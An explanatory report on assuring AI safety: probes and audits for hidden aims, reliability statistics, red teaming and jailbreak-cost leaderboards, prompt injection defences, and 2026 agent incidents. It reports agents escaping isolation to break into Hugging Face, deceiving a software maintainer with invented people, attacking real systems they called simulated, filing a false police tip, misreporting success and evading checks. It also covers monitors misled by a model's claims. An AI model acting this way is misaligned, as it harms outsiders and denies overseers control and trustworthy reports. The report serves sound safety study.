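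Google has since added misuse probes to the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers. The last row of the table supports this, since a single rewrite by another model got more than two-fifths of the attacks past the improved probe.

### From a full account to working monitors

Google's probes look for malicious users, as do similar probes that Anthropic built to detect requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) points out that neither project addresses misaligned models, which might learn during training to evade a probe.

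Developers have since begun to monitor the models' own conduct. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect the hacking as it happens. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes probes as the lowest layer of the system that monitors the agents the company runs internally. *Rogue AI agents* explains that these probes check every token the model produces and escalate suspicious activity for closer investigation. The layers above them include an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, and people who respond.

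Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of a model's mechanisms, but now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team increasingly needs interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, in training and in deployment. It is now working on monitors that inspect activations to detect misalignment that a model does not put into words.

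The change is partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes monitoring their written reasoning less useful. Lindsey also reports a growing need to investigate real incidents. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar turn towards practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Developers now often use interpretability at runtime, although its advocates had presented it as a way to establish trust before deployment. A probe that can stop a payment serves as a runtime safeguard, so developers have to judge it by its missed detections, its false alarms, its speed and its independence from the model.

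Probes are especially weak on independence, because a probe gets all its information from the model it is checking. If a forged invoice fools the payments agent, a probe for deception will find nothing, since the agent is not deceiving anyone. The same invoice defeats both the agent and the probe, which is a common-cause failure. If the firm rents the model over the internet, it usually cannot add its own probe, because it has no access to the activations.

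A monitor also has to be running when something goes wrong. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that neither OpenAI's report nor that of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, mentions anyone examining the models' internal activity. METR's investigators could not run the main model afterwards. Henry attributes the omission partly to immature tools, which struggle with agents that work for a long time in complex environments. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that developers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques, and that some of the most useful techniques may become less effective as AI develops.

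### Whether a clean audit can rule out a bad aim

Critics of interpretability as a basis for trust object that partial understanding cannot rule out a bad aim. An auditor who has identified 30 million out of a billion concepts has covered 3%, and a bad aim may be among the rest.

Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, thinks the field has been too pessimistic about how much of a model it can interpret. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If this is right, audits could become much more thorough. But a model's aim may depend on how millions of neurons work together, and may affect behaviour only in situations the auditor never tries.

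Even an incomplete search can be worthwhile, which is the better reply to the objection. Anthropic tested this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motivation. The motivation produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and an auditor succeeded by identifying the motivation behind them. Auditors with the text descriptions succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data responsible. Auditors without the descriptions succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

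A simple calculation shows how much each side can conclude from such rates. Suppose the audit never raises a false alarm, and a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden bad aim.

| Chance that the audit finds a bad aim if there is one | Chance of a bad aim after an audit that finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 3% | 9.7% |
| 15% | 8.6% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

Raising the detection rate from 3% to 15% makes the auditor five times as likely to catch a bad aim, which could prevent a disaster. But an audit that finds nothing hardly changes the developer's estimate of whether the system has a bad aim. Ten independent audits, each with a 15% chance of finding the aim, would find it 80% of the time, but repeated audits would probably share the same blind spots.

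The rates in Anthropic's experiment may not apply to a real model. Auditing a real model might be easier, because the developer might need only to notice that something is wrong, not name the exact motivation. It might also be harder, because a bad aim in a real model might leave far fewer clues than chocolate in every recipe. Developers have good grounds to delay a release if an audit finds such an aim, but until they can measure how often their audits miss them, a clean result is a much weaker reason to approve a release.

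## How to show that a system survives hostile conditions

When a test finds no problems, the result is informative only to the extent that the test was likely to find any that existed. The same is true of interpretability audits. Armed forces and regulators still expect developers to show that their systems will withstand faults, unfamiliar conditions and attack.

### Who asks for the evidence

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. It requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that they will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of failure includes jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and supply-chain tampering, as well as coding errors and human mistakes, so a weapon that an enemy fools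 has failed even if every part worked.

Under the directive, developers are to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while keeping the weapon able to do its job. This differs from seeking the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. The directive leaves the minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to a senior official.

An earlier version of the Department of Defense directive said that testing and training "will ensure" this performance. In a 2023 commentary for the think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre called the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will perform against countermeasures the enemy has not yet chosen.

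The 2023 wording may change, because President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). That deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public. The order also requires a yearly review, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed review schedule before. Senator Ruben Gallego warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to harm allies or civilians, because the United States could lose the use of foreign bases after such an incident.

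A Senate committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would put the testing standard into law by making the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

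Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for civilian systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in power and water networks. These systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and the article mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. They must also resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour, for example by corrupting training data or feeding the model inputs designed to cause a mistake. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but specifies no failure rate. Under the Act, the European Commission is to encourage work on ways to measure robustness.

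Most high-risk systems were due to come under Article 15 on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. When a developer must comply therefore depends on that amendment and the type of system. A small firm's payments agent would probably not count as high-risk.

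### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can reject any value of p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05, which for small p means p > 3 ÷ n approximately

If a system completes n trials without failing, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million trials, they need about three million trials without a failure. If the system fails during the test, they need more trials.

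| Failures during the test | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Trials needed to support one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 4.7 million |
| 3 | 7.8 ÷ n | 7.8 million |
| 10 | 17.0 ÷ n | 17.0 million |

A fleet of 100 delivery robots, each making 100 crossings a day, would complete three million crossings in 300 days. That is practical for a company that already has a fleet, but less so for one that wants the evidence before its robots go near traffic. The result would also be modest, because at one failure per million crossings the same fleet would still enter a crossing wrongly three or four times a year.

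The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, that testers notice every failure, that the system does not change and that the trials are independent. It is easy to overestimate how independent the trials are. Suppose the three million crossings are all at the same 300 junctions, and the robot's failures depend mainly on the layout of the junction. Crossing one junction 10,000 times then adds little to the first few crossings. The company has in effect tested 300 junctions, so it can conclude only that the robot would fail at no more than about 1% of similar ones.

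Changing the software raises a similar problem. If a company fixes a fault after a million trials, those trials are evidence about the new program only if the fix broke nothing else. For this reason, Directive 3000.09 requires further testing after each change, to show that critical safety features still work.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing would take far too long to show that software meets commercial aviation's reliability targets. Bloomfield and Rushby later argued the same. Running several independently written programs does not shorten the testing, because measuring how often they fail together would take as much testing as measuring one extremely reliable program.

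### What driverless mileage has established

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same statistics to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

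Measuring the death rate takes much more driving than setting an upper limit on it. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are far more common, so a company could show that its cars injure people no more often than human drivers do by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, has since driven far enough to answer some of these questions. Its figures up to September 2025 cover 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, its cars were in about 90% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and about 80% fewer that caused any injury.

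A difference of that size is very unlikely to be luck. Suppose human drivers would have had 30 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had three. By the table above, the upper limit for Waymo is 7.8 crashes, about a quarter of the human figure. Waymo chose the human baseline, and a different one would change the percentages, but the baseline would have to be very wrong to remove the whole difference.

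The evidence about deaths is weaker. Even with no deaths, 127 million miles would support an upper limit of 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate that RAND used. The count is not zero, because in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. This crash belongs in a count of all fatal crashes but not in a count of deaths that Waymo's software caused, so a company should state which count it will use before it looks at the data.

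The results apply to the cities, roads and weather in which the cars drove. They are poor evidence about driving in snow and no evidence about another company's cars. They also combine many versions of Waymo's software. Strictly, the count of miles should restart with each update, but then no company could accumulate enough of them. Waymo therefore also needs evidence that each version is at least as safe as the last, for instance from replaying difficult situations in simulation.

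### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions, some long enough to block traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a junction with a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and it said they got through more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote employee before proceeding. The power cut caused so many requests at once that replies were delayed, and the cars waited in the road. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer confirmations.

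Such a service can fall behind quickly. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour and each reply takes an employee one minute. Twenty employees can answer 1,200 requests an hour, 400 more than they receive. If a power cut makes each car ask ten times an hour, 8,000 requests arrive in the first hour and 6,800 are still waiting at the end of it.

Nobody caused the failure deliberately, and stopping at a dark junction was reasonable for each car separately. But dozens of cars stopping at the same time can hold up fire engines. Testing individual cars at thousands of dark signals would not reveal this hazard, because the weakness was in a service that all the cars shared. To find it, Waymo would have had to test the fleet and its remote staff together, under a load that ordinary driving almost never produces.

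Millions of miles of ordinary driving include very few citywide events. A company can therefore have excellent evidence about single crashes, which happen more or less independently, but almost none about common-cause failures that affect its whole fleet. It can look for such failures by listing what the cars share, such as remote staff, maps, mobile networks and software updates, and then simulating the loss of each.

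### Why attackers break the statistics

Suppose that a payments agent handles all but one in a billion ordinary emails correctly. The probability that three million random test emails include none that make it fail is:

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^3,000,000 ≈ 99.7%

The agent would almost certainly pass, and for ordinary email it would deserve to. But an attacker is not limited to ordinary email. Once the attacker finds an email that works, the overall failure rate depends mainly on how often the attacker uses it:

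failure rate = (1 − q) × r + q × s

Here r is the failure rate on ordinary inputs, q is the share of inputs that come from an attacker, and s is the share of those attacks that succeed. If one email in 10,000 comes from an attacker and half of these attacks succeed, the agent fails once in 20,000 emails, which is 50,000 times the rate among ordinary emails. More tests on ordinary emails would not help, because they measure only r, while the attacker largely controls q and s.

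An attacker can often find a one-in-a-billion input much more easily than its rarity suggests. If an input consists of 30 yes-or-no choices and only one combination makes the system fail, there are about 1.07 billion combinations, and random testing would usually need hundreds of millions of trials. But about 30 trials are enough if the system's response shows after each change whether the attacker has come closer. Real systems rarely give such clear feedback, and the actual effort lies between these extremes. An attacker with a copy of the system can also search in private, so the defender may see nothing before the successful attack.

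The same reasoning applies to physical systems, since an attacker can put a lit panel beside a traffic signal on a delivery robot's route. To account for new attacks, Directive 3000.09 requires a new review of an approved weapon if the countermeasures its developers expect from an enemy change substantially.

Formal proof avoids the sampling problem because it covers every input in a stated set. When nobody can specify the property to be proved, developers have to rely on people who try to break the system.

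### Testing by expert attackers

In red teaming, a successful attack shows that a flaw exists and usually helps the developer repair it. A failed attack shows only that particular people, with a certain amount of time and knowledge of the system, did not find a flaw.

Two teams working separately can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it may have found half of all the flaws, which would make 30 in total. Together the teams have found 25 different flaws, so about five would remain.

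This estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the teams worked independently. Both assumptions tend to fail in ways that make the estimate too low. Teams with similar training find the same obvious flaws and miss the same obscure ones, so their lists overlap heavily. The estimate also cannot account for a kind of attack that neither team considered.

How hard testers try to break a system matters as much as whether they succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences for language models by adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Each defence was tested separately, so these rates do not carry over to commercial products that combine several. They do show that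 blocking nearly all of a fixed list of old attacks is poor evidence of robustness.

A safety case that relies on red teaming should record the testers' skill, time, computing power and access, and whether they could change their attacks after seeing the defence work. Without those details, a reviewer cannot tell whether the system passed because it is robust or because the test was weak.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

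Developers usually report how a model compares with its predecessor, not with competitors' models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026), FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get past each model's safeguards reliably.

The tests covered requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. FAR.AI used an automated toolkit to send several hundred thousand prompts. A jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards, and FAR.AI called one universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It then calculated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with the toolkit.

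| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 across every domain; $24 for cyber alone |

The extremes differ by a factor of more than a hundred. This probably reflects the developers' effort more than the limits of the science, since every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. FAR.AI attributes the best results to more than a year of steady investment in several layers of protection.

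Those layers include training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its reasoning before it answers. The leaderboard therefore measures the combined effect of design-time and runtime work. It cannot show how much of Anthropic's or OpenAI's advantage came from better-behaved models and how much from filters. A firm that downloaded a model and ran it without the developer's filters could not count on the same protection.

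An attack that succeeds on 70% of requests falls below the three-quarters threshold and so doesn't count as universal, although it might be enough for a person who needs one dangerous answer. A model with "none found" may therefore still have answered some harmful requests. FAR.AI also held some attacks back and describes its headline figures as optimistic, because they assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

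FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. It lists attacks that an advanced model should withstand, based entirely on defences that at least one developer already uses. Failing the standard is strong evidence of a problem that better engineering could have prevented. FAR.AI does not treat a pass as certification, because it shows only that the model withstands the listed attacks. Governments could still use the standard to exclude poorly defended models from public contracts.

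### What a cost of attack means

A failed search for an attack can set a lower limit on the cost of finding one, using the same arithmetic as a series of tests that the system passes. Suppose that each attempt costs $0.50 and that 60,000 independent attempts all fail. The success rate is then below about 1 in 20,000 with 95% confidence. An attacker using the same method would therefore need to spend at least $10,000 on average to succeed, though one with a better method might need far less.

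For a criminal who wants money, the cost of attack can be compared with the reward. An attack on N firms is profitable on average if:

N × s × g > F + N × m

Suppose that an attack on a payments agent costs €10,000 to find and €1 to use, and that each attempt has a 50% chance of gaining €2,000. An attacker who tries it once on each target loses money with one target but, on average, makes a profit with 11. If thousands of firms use the same agent, the €10,000 cost of finding the attack is little protection.

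Guards outside the model can help even if they never detect the attack. If every firm capped payments at €500, the attacker would need 41 firms instead of 11. A developer that notices the attack and repairs the weakness within a day also limits how many firms the attacker can reach. Neither measure changes F, the only part of the calculation that the leaderboard estimates.

Cost is a much weaker safeguard against someone who wants to cause mass harm. A government or a well-funded terrorist group could easily pay $14,000 and would not need to recover the money. Security researchers usually set a stricter standard. Nasr and colleagues do not regard a defence as truly secure if a cluster of ordinary processors could overcome it in 24 hours. They contrast this with a defence that would take more computation to overcome than current technology can deliver. No model on the leaderboard has been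 shown to meet the stricter standard.

Attackers can also choose their target. If several models can give the same dangerous help, an attacker only has to pay to break the cheapest one. By the leaderboard's estimates for cyberattacks, that cost was $24, and it would not have changed if the models that were hardest to break had cost twice the estimated $14,000. Stronger safeguards make more difference when a model has abilities that no other available model can match, or when a firm is protecting its own agent and the attacker cannot switch to another.

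The dollar figure leaves out the risk of getting caught. A person who sends thousands of harmful requests may attract attention, and the developer can close the account or call the police. Real attacks are therefore harder than the estimate implies, at least for attackers who fear exposure. But people can share a jailbreak once somebody has found it, so later users may pay almost nothing.

A developer can use the estimated cost of an attack in a safety case if they state who the attacker is, what the attacker would gain and how long the estimate should remain valid. For a payments agent, the argument might be that finding an attack costs more than a thief could steal before the firm's bank stopped the payments. The developer would have to repeat the test whenever the agent, the sums it can pay or the attackers' tools changed. Cheaper computing and better attack software can lower the cost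 of attacking even an unchanged agent.

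## What failures of software agents say about both approaches

Software agents misbehaved often enough in 2026 for people to compare the two approaches on real cases. An attacker can take control of an agent through the material it reads. In the most serious incidents, however, the agents were trying to finish tasks their testers had set, and no attacker was involved.

### How an email can take over an agent

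Well-written software keeps commands apart from data. If a customer registered with a bank under the name "Delete all accounts", no accounts would be deleted, because the program stores the name without running it. A language model has no such separation. The payments agent's model receives the firm's instructions and the email as one text, and any part of that text can affect what it does. Training teaches the model to give the firm's instructions more weight, but does not guarantee that it will. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, therefore compares untrusted text that an agent retrieves to program code.

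In March 2026 a researcher disclosed a weakness of this kind in Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker could plant instructions and extract a user's data just by getting the user to visit a malicious page.

Some defences rely on the model's judgement. A developer can train the model to rank the firm's instructions above everything else, mark the email as data, or add a rule against following orders found in invoices. Other defences are limits enforced by ordinary code, such as a program that rejects any account not on an approved list, whatever the model concludes.

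### Nine set-ups under sustained attack

Deep and colleagues compared both kinds of defence in April 2026. They gave a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro three secrets, including a login token, and had another AI agent try to extract them. The attacking agent sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, rewording the most successful ones each time. It made more than 20,000 attacks in all.

| Defence | What enforces it | Round of the first severe leak |
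|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 9 |
| Filter on incoming messages | Fixed patterns and a second AI model | 39 |
| Rule against revealing secrets | The model | 49 |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | The model | 84 |
| Developer's instructions ranked above the user's | The model | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | The model | 277 |
| Filter on outgoing replies | A fixed program | No leak |
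| All of these defences together | Both | No leak |
| All except the filter on replies | Mainly the model | Minor leaks only |

The reply filter, alone or combined with the other defences, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Deep and colleagues conclude that developers must enforce security boundaries in code. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing, but the table supports their main point. It also shows why short tests mislead, since after 25 rounds the rules at both ends of the prompt had allowed only a trivial leak.

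Removing the filter from the full combination did less damage than that conclusion suggests. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 caused a leak, and even the worst leak scored too low to contain one complete secret. Each of the remaining defences had failed within 2,770 attacks when used alone, but together they kept any secret from leaking in full across all 5,000.

The filter's perfect record is also partly due to the scoring. The filter blocked replies containing exact text from the prompt, and Deep and colleagues counted only exact text as a leak. They acknowledge that a paraphrased or encoded secret could have passed the filter without being counted.

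The result applies to the payments agent where harm can be defined exactly. A program that compares account numbers with a list works like the filter, and no email can change how it works. But an inflated bill from a genuine supplier contains no forbidden text. The attack was also easier than most attacks by email because the attacker saw every reply, whereas someone who sends a false invoice may learn only whether the money arrives.

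The researchers also tested three models with no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reveal all three secrets in one reply. Training may have made Claude much harder to attack. However, each model acted as its own attacker, so Claude may instead have been worse at attacking.

### What strict limits cost

A developer can avoid some leaks by never giving the model the secret. The payments agent doesn't need the bank password if a separate program logs in for it. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) recommends this arrangement, along with narrowing permissions each time an agent passes work to another program.

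Developers can also separate trusted text from untrusted text. In the payments agent, one model would receive only the owner's instructions and write a fixed plan to read the invoice, look up the supplier's account and pay the sum due. A second model, with no tools, would read the email and return only an invoice number and a sum. An attacker who controlled the email could falsify the sum but not add a step or choose the account.

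This makes the agent less useful, because a genuine email can no longer change the plan either. If a supplier writes that it has merged with another company and will send one combined bill, the agent has to stop and ask. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested an agent with a design of this kind. With a security guarantee, it completed 77% of the tasks in a benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

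For a small firm, the main burden of this limit is staff time. Suppose the firm receives 400 invoices a month, and 24 of them come from new suppliers or give new bank details. If a person spends ten minutes checking each of the 24, the checks take four hours a month, which is worthwhile if one fraudulent payment could cost thousands of euros. But an agent that negotiates with strangers all day would need human approval so often that the firm might as well do the work itself.

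Training has also made models harder to hijack. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But the model was not safe in other ways. It was responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered in July 2026.

### Real people in a British hacking test

AISI ran a simulated hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

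Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor basis for comparing the models because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They were working on a difficult task, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the deception, because an agent also deceived in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

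The agents did not have to break out of anything, because AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking in order to measure the models' full abilities. Bhushan calls this an authority failure, meaning that the agent could do more than its task required. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. In effect, it had relied on that training to restrain them.

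A restricted network connection would have prevented the actions whatever the models' aims were. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access. It is also adding checks that each task has a permitted solution, and monitors that can block an action during a test. Its general security monitoring detected the activity three days after the first actions, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

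### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI intended isolation to protect outsiders during its tests. The agents were not allowed to use the internet or, in most cases, to communicate with one another. But they found previously unknown flaws in software they could reach, shared what they had learned, and entered Hugging Face's systems and part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to a research model the company never intended to release.

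The agents were looking for answers to a hacking test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not, so the intrusion gained them nothing, even on the test.

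OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to training. In a training run that contributed to the model, probing of the surrounding systems and unauthorised communication became more common over time. Probing sometimes earned a reward, which may have taught the model to repeat it.

One exchange between agents resembled prompt injection, though no outside attacker was involved. An agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authorisation. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Agents running on the same model could therefore behave very differently depending on what they had read.

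OpenAI had not applied its usual safeguards to these tests. It later found that the software and standing instructions around the public ChatGPT could cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Part of that reduction probably depends on the model's judgement, since standing instructions work only if the model follows them. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is favourable because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

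An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. In late May, one team at OpenAI noticed agents communicating and using the internet. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

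OpenAI changed both the limits on its models and how it trains them. It isolated test environments more strictly and made monitoring compulsory for tests and training in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible and training them to distrust unauthorised instructions. It put its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence about the models' behaviour.

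### A simulation that was real

Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation.

By September, Anthropic had re-run parts of the tests with altered evidence and changed its view, concluding that the models had interpreted what they saw in ways that let them continue. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

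Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. The model attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. For this model, clearer instructions might have prevented much of the harm.

Anthropic then recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic thinks updated training accounts for the improvement, but it also believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. Isolation would have been the more complete remedy here, but OpenAI's agents had escaped from an isolated environment.

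One kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it read the model's reasoning and accepted the claim that the systems were simulated. This was a common-cause failure, since the same mistaken claim misled both the agent and the monitor. In retrospective tests, Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of protection. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify isolation before each test, confirm that tasks are solvable and monitor the runs. It also wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because a model that is told it has no access and discovers that it does may doubt that anything around it is real.

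To investigate the role of training, Anthropic trained a model on 80 exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave to that degree. This is good evidence that faulty training can cause such behaviour, though Anthropic doesn't consider it the only cause of the real incidents.

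### A false tip to the police

Some failures came from incomplete instructions. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a police tip form. The model wrote in it that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

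The police said the tip had gone to spam and nobody had investigated it. They called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In other tests, Claude agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications, but the State Department processed none of them (Stan, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups these actions with cases in which Claude exploited basic software flaws, reached restricted data or got round limits on its tools. The company considers them much less severe than the earlier incidents. It has turned off live internet access for internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

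A list of permitted actions would have stopped the tip, because the testers would have had to approve form submissions first. Better judgement would also have stopped it, because a model that considered who would read the form would have had good reason not to invent a witness. Such judgement is most valuable where testers cannot foresee every page an agent will visit.

### How far the incidents apply to ordinary use

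Nearly all these failures happened in tests with fewer safeguards than public products have. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially. A model in a hacking exercise may therefore break rules partly because it assumes the test measures only its hacking skill.

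Agents also misbehave in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions. In about 2% of them, agents seriously misrepresented their success, and in about 2% they evaded checks on their work. Some merged code without permission or falsely reported that a reviewer had approved it. An independent program that runs the tests and controls merging would stop much of this, even if nobody knew why the agents did it.

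The safeguards in public products might have stopped some of the worst incidents. Anthropic checked whether its own products would have stopped the three break-ins it had studied in depth. The filters against hacking that come with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the program that checks autonomous actions in Claude Code, its programming tool, would have blocked two. These checks are weaker evidence about new kinds of failure because Anthropic already knew about the incidents.

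### Slowing development

After the incidents, both companies slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It reports significant costs and delays to its research. Anthropic stopped its higher-risk training exercises for several weeks, and at the end of August some still needed human review. In April it had frozen all changes to its training exercises for about a month, because new ones were arriving faster than it could vet them. It flagged more than 10% of the exercises for faults such as rewarding cheating, and put them back only after repairs.

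A company that slows down alone may fall behind less careful competitors. Anthropic therefore supports a verifiable arrangement for the whole industry, and some of its senior leaders and many of its employees have signed a letter calling for more coordination.

Holding back a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which mainly involved a model that no customer could use. Keeping a model internal protects the public from misuse by customers, but the company still needs to give the model good aims, put working limits around it, or do both.

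| Failure | Source of danger | What better alignment would have changed | What runtime limits would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
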